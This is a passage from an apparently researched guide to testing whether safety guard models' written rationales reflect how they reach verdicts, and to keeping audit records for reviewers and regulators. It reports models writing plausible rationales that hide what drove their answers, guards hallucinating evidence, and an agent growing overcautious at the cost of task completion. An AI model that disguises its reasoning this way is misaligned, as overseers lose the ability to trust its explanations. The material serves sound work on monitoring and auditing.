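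Most of these tests come from research on general language models. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models write plausible rationales that omit the feature that drove the answer, as Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) recount in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues found that how much an answer depends on its rationale varies with the model's size and the task.

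In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found unfaithful reasoning under ordinary prompts as well as trick questions. *Mind the GAP* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases. Studies from 2026 look more closely at when a model settles on its answer, which is also the main dispute about guards.

### Writing the rationale again

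Na sampled new rationales from a reasoning guard and took a majority vote over the resulting verdicts. The final verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. Na concludes that the rationale mostly justifies an answer the guard has already reached.

A changed verdict suggests that the rationale influenced the decision, because the input and the weights stay the same and only the rationale differs. A stable verdict is harder to interpret. A guard that relied on its rationale could also give the same verdict each time, because its rationales for one input would tend to make the same points.

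Taking a majority vote also hides some of the variation between samples. Suppose 70% of a guard's rationales for a request end in "harmful" and 30% in "unharmful". A vote over five of them returns "harmful" about 84% of the time, so a tester who started from a "harmful" verdict would record a change in only about 16% of trials. Reporting how often individual samples give different verdicts would better show how much the verdict depends on the text of the rationale.

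### Reading the verdict from internal states

Na also used a linear probe, a weighted sum of the guard's internal numbers that predicts the label. Na fitted the probe at the token where the verdict is due, then applied it to an early, a middle and a late token. The probe's confidence that the input was harmful was about 0.67 at both the early and late tokens. Na infers that the guard settles on its verdict before it writes the rationale.

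But the early token is already part of the rationale, so the measurement starts too late to support that claim. A tester would have to apply the probe before the guard writes anything.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a different decision, whether a model calls an external tool. Their linear probe predicted the choice from the model's internal state before the model generated any text. They then altered that state along the direction associated with the decision, a technique called steering. This flipped the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning often justified the flipped choice. Steering shows that the early state affects the decision, which a probe alone can't show. The same experiment on a guard would be a much stronger test of Na's claim.

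The flat value of 0.67 is also a little odd. Once a reasoning guard has finished its rationale, it usually gives its own verdict a probability close to 0 or 1. A probe that gives 0.67 at the same point may be detecting something more stable than the verdict, such as the topic. A prompt about explosives is still about explosives, whatever the guard decides. A flat average could also hide rises and falls in individual cases.

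#### The next word or the final answer

Han and colleagues found another way to misread a probe. They gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and looked at the moment just before a wrong candidate appeared in the reasoning. They trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the model's final answer.

With Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing. The probe for the final answer was right only 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. It could not detect the final answer 16 tokens before the model first wrote it in its conclusion, but was 85.7% accurate one token before. A probe that seems to reveal a decision may therefore be detecting a word the model is about to write.

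The result doesn't hold everywhere. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on general knowledge questions, using a probe that drew on all of the reasoning so far, the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. The model, task and probe all changed at once, so the researchers can't identify the cause of the difference.

A guard's rationale about a fraudulent request may use the word "harmful" many times. Na fitted the probe at the point where the guard is about to write its verdict, so the probe may also respond to that word in the rationale. A tester could check this with rationales that briefly argue against their own conclusion, such as "This may look harmful, but it is a history question". If the probe's score rises before "harmful" and falls afterwards, the probe is tracking the wording.

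Probes can also miss a decision. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that linear probes on single tokens performed near chance at predicting a model's final answer, while probes that pooled information across many tokens succeeded. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't decided yet.

### Forcing an early answer

In a 2023 study, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning off at some point and made it answer immediately. If that answer matched the one it gave after its full reasoning, the rest of the text probably wasn't needed to reach it.

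Boppana and colleagues compared early answers and probes with a monitor, a separate language model that checked whether the reasoning so far had reached an answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which has harder, graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Redux, early answers and probes revealed the final answer long before the monitor could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved at more similar rates.

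To measure this, they compared how quickly the probe and the reader became more accurate as the text grew. A difference near zero between the two rates means that the answer develops along with the written reasoning.

| Model | Gap on easier questions | Gap on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is clear for DeepSeek-R1 and weaker for gpt-oss-120b. Difficulty also depends on the model. On the easier questions, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small guard may likewise need its rationale to decide cases that a larger one can decide immediately.

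Chegini and colleagues applied the early-answer test to safety classification. They stopped the model after each token of its reasoning, added the start of the verdict field, and recorded the probability of "Unsafe". For one harmless ToxicChat input, this probability rose from 9% to 99% in an 8-billion-parameter Llama without safety fine-tuning. When they averaged over false positives, the probability rose during the reasoning in every setting they tested, including for a Llama fine-tuned on the GuardReasoner data.

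Only the text changes between one early answer and the next, so the text must cause the rise. That is good evidence that rationales can change verdicts. But the averages include only false positives, so they don't show that reasoning generally pushes harmless inputs towards "unsafe". Even if reasoning lowered scores as often as it raised them, the average would still rise, because inputs whose scores went up would become false positives and be counted, while those whose scores went down would be left out.

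The early values also need some caution, because a guard that learned to give its label after a complete rationale may give an unreliable probability when a tester interrupts it mid-sentence.

### Reconciling the two findings

Na's flat probe and the climbing confidence in *Reasoning's Razor* seem to contradict each other, but the measurements differ in several ways.

| | Na | Chegini and colleagues |
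|---|---|---|
| Models | Guard trained to write GuardReasoner's rationales | General 7B and 8B models, and an 8B model fine-tuned on GuardReasoner's data |
| Inputs | Resampling rate covers all tested inputs | Trajectories cover false positives only |
| Readout | Probe on internal states at three points | Model's own probability of "Unsafe" after each token |

The difference in models can't be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned Llama was trained on the same rationales and its confidence also rose. The choice of inputs probably matters more. A guard's verdict could be stable on most inputs, while on a few its written reasoning leads it to raise a false alarm.

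The two results are compatible. With reasoning on, the fine-tuned Llama flagged 15.3% of harmless items. If a third of those had started below 50%, the text would have reversed the verdict on about 5% of harmless items, close to the rate at which Na's resampling changed verdicts. However, the one-third share is an assumption, and the two tests measure different things.

Running the same guard with and without its rationale is a more direct test. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning usually raised accuracy, by up to 11.1% among their fine-tuned models, which include the safety guard and models that check answers against documents. A change in accuracy means that some verdicts changed, but part of the gain may come from a default threshold that suited the mode without a rationale badly, rather than from the reasoning. The two modes could also disagree more often than the gain suggests,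 because corrections and new mistakes cancel out in the accuracy figures.

In NVIDIA's test of Nemotron 3.5 on nine custom policies, turning reasoning on raised F1 by more than ten points on one policy and lowered it by more than ten on another. Overall, the rationale seems to make little difference to most verdicts on familiar content, but it changes enough of them that Na's claim that verdicts are "fixed before the chain is written" is too strong.

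### What the information argument rules out

Na also gives a theoretical reason to expect little from a rationale:

I(Y; R | X) = 0

- X is the input, R is the rationale, and Y is the correct label.
- I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much R reveals about Y to someone who already knows X.

The value is zero because the guard writes the rationale from the input alone. Na acknowledges that this limits information but not computation. The numbers 47 and 86 already determine their product, yet most people need to write down some steps to find it. Written steps might similarly help a guard apply a rule with several exceptions.

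The equation also concerns the correct label, while faithfulness concerns the guard's own verdict, which can be wrong. If a guard calls a borderline request harmful in six out of ten attempts, someone who knows only the request has about 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the verdict, nearly as much as for a coin toss. Reading the rationale removes almost all of that uncertainty. The rationale can therefore be highly informative about the guard's verdict even though it adds no evidence about the correct label.

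Let ŷ₀ be the verdict the guard would give from the input alone, and ŷ its verdict after reasoning. Na argues that if ŷ₀ and ŷ agree with probability at least 1 − ε, reasoning overturns a wrong first verdict with probability at most ε. Na takes the 5.08% from resampling as a measure of ε.

Resampling doesn't measure ε, because it compares verdicts that all follow a rationale, and measuring ε requires a verdict without one. The bound applies to the share of all inputs, not the share of errors, which makes it easy to misread. In the REALGUARD evaluation, GuardReasoner-1B was wrong on about 13% of requests. If its first verdicts were wrong equally often, changing 5 verdicts in every 100 could correct up to 5 of the 13 errors, or 38%.

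That is only an upper limit, and some of the changes would surely introduce errors. Na's training comparison on a single Llama model is better evidence that reasoning doesn't correct many mistakes, because accuracy was the same with and without rationales. A rationale can affect the verdict without making it more accurate.

### Why training encourages justification after the fact

GuardReasoner learned from rationales that GPT-4o wrote to fit known labels. Its training never checked whether the reasons it wrote matched the internal processing that favored the label. If GuardReasoner already favors one verdict when it starts to write, it has learned how to write reasons that support that verdict.

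Language models can usually argue for either verdict, as GPT-4o-mini did when it helped label the training data for LEG. A convincing argument is therefore weak evidence of how the model reached its verdict.

For classification-first guards, the order of generation settles part of the question. The guard produces its label from the input, then its explanation from the input and the label:

P(Y, R | X) = P(Y | X) × P(R | X, Y)

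Here the guard gives its verdict, Y, before the explanation, R, so R cannot influence Y. R could still be accurate, because the guard still has access to the words that led to the label when it writes the explanation. But training a guard to imitate written explanations does not particularly reward it for identifying those words rather than writing what usually follows such a label.

An operator who controls the output can test this by replacing the label with its opposite and letting the guard write its explanation from there. In the mousetrap example, the guard would have to explain why the sales copy is allowed, perhaps because mousetraps are ordinary household goods. If it produces explanations for false labels as fluently as for true ones, its explanations mostly follow from the label. Esakkiraja and colleagues' steering results suggest that many models would do this.

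### Editing the evidence that the guard cites

The most practical test for an operator is to change the part of the input that the rationale relies on. If a guard cites the weasels when it blocks the mousetrap request, the operator can change "weasels" to "mice" and run the request again. If the verdict stays the same, the weasels weren't necessary for it. If the verdict changes, the word mattered, though perhaps not for the reason the rationale gives.

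The tester should also edit something that the rationale doesn't mention, such as asking for five selling points instead of three. A guard that changes its verdict after any small edit is unstable, and its response to the weasel edit shows little about the explanation. When a rationale cites two phrases, the tester should remove each one separately and then both together. If either phrase is enough to trigger the verdict, removing just one would leave the verdict unchanged and wrongly suggest that the phrase played no part.

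A different version of the test edits the rationale and leaves the input unchanged. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports a similar test on AI agents that receive a guard's predictions about their planned actions as feedback. With an agent built on Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the predictions with irrelevant content raised the safety score by 3.46 points and lowered task completion by 10.49 points. Completely reversing the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1 but a task completion score of 13.7.

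The agent apparently became more cautious when it received feedback, even if the content was useless. A tester who measured only safety would have missed the damage. The experiment tested an agent that reads a guard's text, so it doesn't show whether a guard's own verdict depends on its rationale. To test that, a tester would have to insert a reversed rationale into the guard's output and check whether the verdict changes to match.

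### Asking a judge to recover the verdict

A person or another model can read a rationale without seeing the verdict and identify which verdict it supports. Comparing that with the guard's verdict catches rationales that contradict the decision. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) calls it under-enforcement when the rationale identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement when the rationale supports allowing the content but the verdict is "unsafe".

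They trained a guard, also called ConsisGuard, on rationales that scored well on a combined measure:

S_pec = λ × S_pg + (1 − λ) × S_de

- S_pg is a judge's score for how correctly the rationale applies the written policy.
- S_de is a judge's score for whether the verdict follows from the rationale.
- λ sets the balance between the two.

ConsisGuard reduced both kinds of contradiction compared with ordinary training on rationales. But models with higher consistency scores did not always moderate better. In one comparison on prompts, a version trained with direct preference optimization scored 9.65 for consistency and 80.69 for F1, while ConsisGuard scored 9.36 and 81.58.

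A contradiction between the rationale and the verdict shows that something went wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the rationale reflects the decision, because a guard that reached its verdict first and then wrote a rationale to match would also pass this check.

Contradictions may be more common on some tasks than others. *BEAVER* (2025) reports a test of two general reasoning models with a method that bounds the probability of a bad answer. When the models decided in their reasoning to refuse a toxic prompt, the answer was still risky in 5.8% of cases for one model and 3.0% for the other. When the reasoning contained a secure draft of code, the final answer was risky in 22% and 49% of cases. The test used only ten prompts per task, so the exact rates are uncertain, but an auditor who read only the reasoning would have missed these failures.

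#### REALGUARD's separate explainer

A separate model, called an audit decoder, generates REALGUARD's explanations from the guard's numerical states and the conversation. Liu and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B to test whether the correct label could be recovered from each explanation and whether the explanation was acceptable for an audit. An acceptable explanation has to be broadly consistent with the conversation and give enough support for a judgment, but it can be brief or incomplete.

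| What the audit decoder receives | Label recovery, F1 | Explanations judged acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and states of the 8B guard | 83.86 | 87.73% |
| States of the 8B guard only | 82.07 | 58.95% |
| Conversation only | 82.25 | 83.75% |

Without the conversation, the judge could recover the label almost as well, but about 41% of the explanations were unacceptable. An explanation might correctly call a request harmful while describing a weapon the user never mentioned. Label recovery is therefore a poor test of whether an explanation is grounded, meaning true of the content.

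In the last row, a decoder that never saw the guard's internal states still produced acceptable explanations 83.75% of the time. Evidently, a capable model can usually write a good explanation from the conversation alone, without knowing how the guard reached its verdict. Adding the states raised the rate by four percentage points. The states may contain some of the guard's reasoning, or they may only reveal which label the explanation should support. Giving a decoder the conversation and the guard's label, but not its states, would help distinguish these possibilities.

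The scoring is also limited as a test of faithfulness because Liu and colleagues compared the recovered label with the benchmark's correct label instead of the guard's own verdict, and the judge could consult the conversation. An explanation that pointed to the right answer would therefore score well even if the guard had decided the opposite.

People who checked 386 explanations agreed with the judge about acceptability in 94.8% of cases, which suggests that the judge applied the criteria reasonably well. Liu and colleagues also give an example of a fluent explanation that is wrong. A user asks "Is digoxen fatal?", presumably meaning digoxin, a heart drug that can kill in overdose, and the assistant says that it isn't. The guard wrongly classifies the response as unharmful, and the decoder's explanation is that the response gives factual information without negative implications. Liu and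 colleagues state that the usefulness of such explanations for review does not show that they are causally faithful.

### Checking whether the explanation is true of the content

Groundedness is easier to test than faithfulness, because the tester can compare the explanation with the content and doesn't need to know what happened inside the guard. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, did this for guards that judge memes. They define a visual evidence score (VES) for what the rationale claims to see:

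VES(r, I) = (1/n) × Σ s(eᵢ, I)

- r is the rationale and I is the image.
- e₁ to eₙ are the separate visual claims in the rationale.
- s is 1 if the image supports a claim and 0 if it doesn't.

A language model splits the rationale into claims, leaving out opinions, and a vision model checks each claim against the image. A rationale with four visual claims, three of them true, scores 0.75.

A safety attribution score (SAS) covers what the rationale makes of those claims:

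SAS = 1 − (H_OF + H_UF + H_MA) / 3

- H_OF is the rate of over-flagging, where the guard calls harmless content harmful and names a harm that isn't there.
- H_UF is the rate of under-flagging, where it calls harmful content harmless and names no harm.
- H_MA is the rate of misattribution, where it correctly calls content harmful but gives the wrong target, type of harm or stance.

For this score, the judge receives only the rationale and treats its visual claims as true. Over-flagging and under-flagging both require a wrong verdict, so these two of the three components overlap with ordinary accuracy. Misattribution is the most useful component for judging explanations because it catches correct verdicts with incorrect reasons.

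The team tested eight methods against a baseline that describes the image and reasons step by step. Three use longer workflows, such as retrieving similar memes or holding a debate between models. The other five can inspect parts of the image more closely. The four datasets cover memes about COVID-19, US politics, misogyny and LGBTQ+ issues.

Accuracy often rose while groundedness fell. Each cell below gives the baseline's score and then the method's, in percent. The models are the 7B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL.

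| Method, model size and subject | Accuracy | VES | SAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-CoT+, 7B, COVID-19 | 66.4 → 72.0 | 73.3 → 63.9 | 80.7 → 84.8 |
| U-CoT+, 32B, COVID-19 | 60.5 → 72.6 | 69.1 → 59.1 | 87.5 → 87.3 |
| DeepEyes, 32B, misogyny | 69.3 → 82.8 | 80.6 → 74.1 | 89.4 → 79.1 |
| ALARM, 32B, COVID-19 | 60.5 → 66.4 | 69.1 → 73.3 | 87.5 → 74.0 |
| Thyme, 7B, LGBTQ+ issues | 60.2 → 74.6 | 75.7 → 77.5 | 72.7 → 65.3 |

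With U-CoT+ on the larger model, accuracy rose by 12.1 points while the share of supported visual claims fell by 10. U-CoT+ first turns the meme into a text description and then reasons about the text, so mistakes in the description may carry over into the rationale. With ALARM and Thyme, visual claims became more accurate while the account of the harm got worse. An operator who chose a guard by its accuracy could easily end up with worse explanations.

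The errors were concentrated in details such as colors, counts and relationships between people or objects. These details can matter a great deal for safety, since a guard that sees two people but confuses which one is attacking the other may name the wrong victim. Methods with image tools often didn't use them. With DyFo, which lets the model decide when to inspect an image, the 7B model used a tool on only 21% to 28% of memes.

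The team's remedy is a reinforcement learning method called TCG-RL, which rewards the guard for correct verdicts and for visual claims that the image supports. It also compares each rationale with a reference that a model wrote without using image tools. The guard gets a bonus if its VES exceeds the reference's by more than a set margin, and a penalty if it falls short by more than that margin.

| Subject of the memes | Accuracy, baseline → TCG-RL | VES, baseline → TCG-RL | SAS, baseline → TCG-RL |
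|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 66.4 → 78.0 | 73.3 → 94.5 | 80.7 → 82.7 |
| US politics | 56.9 → 65.3 | 76.4 → 97.0 | 76.6 → 76.8 |
| Misogyny | 71.4 → 77.3 | 81.4 → 97.8 | 75.9 → 86.0 |
| LGBTQ+ issues | 60.2 → 76.8 | 75.7 → 95.8 | 72.7 → 78.5 |

Standard reinforcement learning also improved accuracy but left VES between 71.2% and 79.9%, so the grounding rewards clearly changed the rationales. How much they improved the rationales is less certain, because TCG-RL trains on the same kind of score that the team uses to evaluate it. A guard can raise its VES by making fewer claims, or safer ones such as "a man is standing", without explaining the harm any better. The smaller gains in SAS on two datasets are a reason to suspect that this partly explains the higher VES. Human checks, or a verifier not used in training, would give a more reliable estimate.

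Text guards can also invent evidence. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the guard's reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it received. OpenAI did not directly optimize the reasoning, partly to avoid making it less useful for monitoring. Training a guard to write text that satisfies a judge, as ConsisGuard and TCG-RL do, may remove some invented claims. It may also teach the guard to write whatever the judge scores highly, which would make a good score weaker evidence of faithfulness.

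An operator can catch some invented rules without retraining the guard. If every clause in the policy has a number and the guard must cite one, a program can reject citations to clauses that don't exist. A person or a second model can then compare the guard's description of each valid clause with its actual wording.

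## Keeping records that reviewers and regulators can use

People audit guards for at least three reasons, and each requires different information in the log. A moderator handling an appeal has to review one decision. An analyst wants error rates over thousands of decisions. The person whose message the guard blocked wants to know which rule they broke and how to appeal.

Fixed labels and scores suit analysts, who can count them and compare one month with the next. Moderators need to see what triggered the guard and which rule it applied, so words quoted from the message and a clause number help them most, with a rationale for hard cases. The affected person needs a short explanation specific to their message.

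Labels might show that blocks for violent crime doubled in March, but they can't show that half of the new blocks were of requests from photographers asking how to "shoot" a wedding. Reading a few rationales would probably reveal the mistake. Rationales can also expose an unclear rule, as they did with the vague clause in the bereavement policy.

### Whether explanations make moderators faster

Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, tested explanations on 25 professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged whether 2,400 posts broke the platform's rules, with 800 posts in each of three settings:

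- The post alone.
- The post with the text of the rule it had supposedly broken, which the team calls a generic explanation.
- The post with its important words tagged, which they call a structured explanation. In a post comparing immigrants to parasites, the tags would mark "immigrants" as the target and the rest as a dehumanizing comparison.

The explanations came from human annotations, because the best available model produced correct structured explanations only about half the time. The study included some errors to keep the task realistic. In every setting, 10% of the posts broke no rule. In the settings with explanations, another 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. The order of the settings varied between moderators.

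| Compared with the post alone | Rule text | Tagged words |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 seconds (not significant) | −1.34 seconds |
| Moderators who got faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators with no significant change | 52% | 52% |
| Moderators who got slower | 28% | 12% |

The tags cut the average decision time of 18.14 seconds per post by 7.4%, saving about 22 minutes for every 1,000 posts. Accuracy didn't change significantly in either setting. The rule text made no difference, probably because these moderators already knew the rules. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the rule text only when in doubt and 12% had ignored it, while 84% preferred the tags.

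The rule text resembles a category label with its definition, and the tags resemble LEG's highlighted words, so neither kind of explanation was a free-text rationale. GuardReasoner's output averages about 260 tokens, perhaps 190 words, which would take most people around 45 seconds to read. That is more than twice as long as the moderators spent on a whole post, so showing a full rationale every time would probably slow routine review.

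Calabrese and colleagues suggest adding free text for complex posts, where they think it could improve accuracy but not speed. The moderators said that when they were unsure in their regular work, it was usually because of slang, unfamiliar symbols or missing cultural context. Free text can explain what a slang term means, which highlighting the term doesn't do.

### Explanations that mislead reviewers

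A persuasive rationale can also lead a reviewer to accept a wrong verdict. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), Wang, Hee and colleagues had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, argue that each of 100 tweets was hateful and then that it wasn't. They recruited 2,400 crowdworkers to rate the tweets' hatefulness from 1 to 5 after seeing one argument, both or neither.

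| Argument shown | Average rating, non-hateful tweets | Average rating, hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| "Hateful" only | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| "Not hateful" only | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both | 3.14 | 3.97 |

Showing raters a single argument moved their ratings of non-hateful tweets by almost half a point in the direction the argument supported. Most guards that write rationales produce this kind of one-sided argument. Showing them both arguments left the average ratings almost unchanged, which is a reason to consider a guard such as ARBITER that already writes arguments for both sides.

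Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets, but that figure is less reliable. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority of three raters disagreed with the majority of three other raters who had seen no explanation. The original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets, so two groups of three would sometimes disagree anyway. A second group without explanations would have shown how often. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence, because they match the direction of each explanation's argument.

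Showing both sides takes more reading. The longer version of the paired arguments averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it didn't scroll to the end. When the team excluded them, misclassifications fell further.

Wrong explanations did not make the Snapchat moderators less accurate. Their training may have protected them, or tagged words may be less persuasive than a paragraph. Both studies used social media posts, so a chatbot operator should test its own reviewers. *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (2023) describes a suitable design, in which people see a post with no explanation, a human-written one or one from ChatGPT. An operator could substitute its guard's rationales, include some for verdicts known to be wrong, and count how often reviewers accept them. Until then, a simple precaution is to ask reviewers to record their own verdict before they open the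 rationale.

### GuardReasoner's relabeling exercise

Liu and colleagues had three annotators recheck the benchmark labels that differed from GuardReasoner-8B's predictions. The annotators had master's degrees in technical subjects and experience with language models. They agreed with one another 93.8% of the time and settled the rest by majority vote.

With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner-8B's average F1 on prompts rose from 81.09 to 89.92, while GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, gained 3.3 points and Llama Guard 3 gained 0.9. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, Llama Guard 3 led GuardReasoner-8B by 7.7 points before the corrections and trailed it by 5.7 afterward.

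The exercise is biased in GuardReasoner's favor as a measure of accuracy. The three annotators saw its prediction and explanation before deciding, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that this would make them more likely to agree with it. The annotators' high agreement with one another does little to rule out this bias, because all three read the same explanation.

The review also covered only cases that counted against the guard, so it could only raise the guard's score. Suppose a guard disagrees with 150 of a benchmark's 1,000 labels, and annotators side with it on 60 of them, which cuts its errors from 150 to 90. If 40 of the 850 labels it agreed with are also wrong, a review of all 1,000 labels would find 130 errors.

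Reviewing disagreements is still a good way to find mislabeled training data, but a fair score requires annotators who can't see the guard's output and a random sample that includes cases where the guard and the benchmark agree.

### Measuring error rates from the log

To find false alarms in live traffic, reviewers can read a random sample of blocked messages. Misses are harder to find because they are rare among the messages that passed. In the earlier example of 10,000 messages, the guard passed 9,511, of which 7 were harmful. A random sample of 1,000 passed messages would contain no harmful ones about half the time.

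Scores make the search for misses more efficient. Suppose 500 of the passed messages scored just below the threshold, and 5 of the 7 misses are among them. Reviewers could read all 500, plus a random 500 of the other 9,011. The analyst would count each miss from the first group once and each miss from the second group 18 times, because each message sampled from the second group represents about 18 messages.

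This works only if the log includes messages the guard allowed, though for most of those a verdict, a score and a reference to the message are enough. It works less well for a guard that writes its rationale before its verdict, because its scores cluster near 0 and 1.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

In the European Union, Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires hosting services to give affected users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" for restricting content as illegal or contrary to their terms. Restrictions include demoting a post as well as removing it. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the article.

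Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, summarizes what the statement must contain. A guard's log can supply only part of it.

| Required content | Where an operator would get it |
|---|---|
| The restriction and, where relevant, its territory and duration | The system that carried out the restriction |
| The facts and circumstances relied on | Quoted evidence, plus any user report |
| Whether automated means were used | Model version and any human reviewer's entry |
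| The legal or contractual ground, and why the content falls under it | Policy clause and rationale |
| How to seek redress | The operator's own appeals information |

A label-only guard can identify the ground, but someone or something else has to explain why this particular message falls under it.

Online platforms must also send their statements, without personal data, to a public database. The European Commission's *General FAQ* defines online platforms as hosting services that make users' content available to the public, such as marketplaces and social networks. A private chatbot doesn't publish its users' messages, so the database duty may not apply to it. Its operator should get legal advice on whether Article 17 applies. A marketplace that used the same guard to remove listings would have to comply with both Article 17 and the database duty.

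The DSA Transparency Database listed more than 4.7 billion statements in mid-November 2026. The European Commission's *API and Schema* sets out the database's format, which combines closed lists with free text. A platform must choose one of 16 categories, such as "Scams and/or fraud", and state whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. It must also describe the facts it relied on in up to 5,000 characters and explain why the content breaks the rule or law in up to 2,000.

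Platforms can add optional keywords to give more detail about the category. If none fits, they can select "Not captured by any other keyword" and write their own. The same pattern is sensible for a guard's log, because reviewers can still count the listed keywords and can use the free-text ones to see what the list is missing.

Data from the closed fields also stays available longer and is easier to obtain. Statements stay on the search page for six months and in the public download files for 18, while the dashboard keeps aggregate statistics for five years. A lighter version of the download files omits the longest text fields. The database excludes the moderated content, so an outside reader can't check whether a stated reason is true of the post.

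### How informative the free text is

Platforms often give few specifics. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) reviews earlier research on the database. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) found that the free text was frequently formulaic and machine-generated, and *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) found that platforms seldom used the optional fields. Another study found that nearly half of the platforms supplied nothing meaningful beyond the mandatory category.

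Brandes examined 25 statements, each from a different platform. Only 7 identified what it was about the item that broke the rule. One of these explained that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use. Another 15 restated the ground or category, described the process or named no rule, and the remaining 3 named a narrower rule without saying how it applied to the item. Under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted during coding, 24 of the 25 didn't explain why the item fell under the rule.

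The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements before Brandes checked the results. Taking one statement per platform also gives a tiny marketplace as much weight as a service that files millions of them. But the result is consistent with the larger studies, and some of the examples are hard to dispute. One platform filled the required field for facts with "VIDE", the French word for "empty".

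Brandes treats text as generic if the platform could truthfully reuse it whenever it made the same kind of decision for the same stated reason. An operator can apply this test to a guard's rationales. "This message violates our policy on impersonation" is generic, while "You asked for a new birthday text written as your late wife" is not.

### A worked audit record

Clause V1 of the bereavement policy, for example, bans new messages in a dead person's voice, so the guard blocks a user who asks, "Write a birthday text to our son from my late wife". The entries below are invented.

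| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Violates; blocked | Counting and appeals |
| Score | 0.91; threshold 0.80 | Finding close calls and testing other thresholds |
| Reference category | None of S1 to S14 | Comparing months and guards |
| Open category | Impersonating a dead relative | Spotting harms missing from the list |
| Quoted evidence | "from my late wife" | Letting a reviewer check quickly |
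| Policy clause | V1, policy version 3 | Finding faulty rules |
| Rationale | "The user wants a new message in the voice of their late wife. It doesn't repeat her own words, so A2 doesn't apply." | Hard cases and drafting the user's explanation |
| Model version | Guard 2.1, reasoning on | Rerunning the decision and explaining sudden changes |

The record also needs the time, a reference to the stored message, and space for a human reviewer's verdict. A public version would replace the quotation with a description such as "a message in a deceased family member's voice", because the user's words may contain personal data. The version sent to the user may have to omit details that would help someone evade the guard.

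The record should show when the guard wrote its rationale. Brandes notes that American courts distrust reasons that an agency gives only after its decision. Under a 2020 Supreme Court ruling, an agency may elaborate on its original reason but may not provide a new one. That rule doesn't bind a chatbot company, but the same concern applies to an explanation generated months later for an appeal. Even a rationale written at the time of the decision may not reflect how the guard reached it.

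Making a field mandatory doesn't ensure that it contains anything useful. Brandes tested a format for decision records and found that it accepted a record in which all 19 of the fields meant to explain the decision were blank. A program can catch some bad entries in a guard's log by checking that:

- the quoted evidence appears word for word in the stored message;
- the cited clause exists in that version of the policy;
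- the score, threshold and verdict are consistent;
- the same rationale doesn't appear in hundreds of other records.

These checks can't show that a record is true. Brandes rewrote a record to hide a dissenting vote, and the altered version passed every automated check. Only a separate source, such as the original voting log, would have exposed the change. In a survey that Brandes cites, some practitioners said that colleagues had altered records, in one case in bulk before an audit. An operator should therefore store messages separately from the guard's records and keep the log in a form that staff can add to but not edit.

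### Folding open names into groups

An analyst has to group a guard's open categories before counting them. Suppose that in one month the guard flags 80 messages related to death:

| Name the guard wrote | Messages | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonating a dead relative | 31 | Speaking as the dead |
| Posthumous impersonation | 14 | Speaking as the dead |
| Fake message from the deceased | 9 | Speaking as the dead |
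| Grief harassment | 6 | Abuse of bereaved people |
| Blaming a mourner | 3 | Abuse of bereaved people |
| Identity fraud | 5 | Fraud |
| Emotional manipulation | 12 | Unresolved |

The most common name covers 31 messages, but the harm it describes accounts for at least 54. "Emotional manipulation" could belong to either of the first two groups, so someone has to read those 12 messages. The procedure is as follows:

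1. List every distinct name with its count, and let a program merge differences in capitals, plurals and punctuation.
2. Have a person assign each remaining name to a group after reading a few of the messages behind it.
3. Give each message one main group, and write down which group takes priority when two fit.
4. Keep an "unresolved" group and report its size. If it grows, the groups probably need revising.
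5. Store the table of names and groups separately, with a version number, and leave the original names in the records.

A language model can suggest groups, but a person should check them. Ranucci and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort passages from platforms' terms and conditions into the database's categories. When a human annotator labeled 75 of the passages, only 30% of the model's category assignments matched the annotator's. The study used only one annotator, and long legal passages are probably harder to sort than short names, so this figure is a reason for caution but not an estimate of how accurately a model would group short names.

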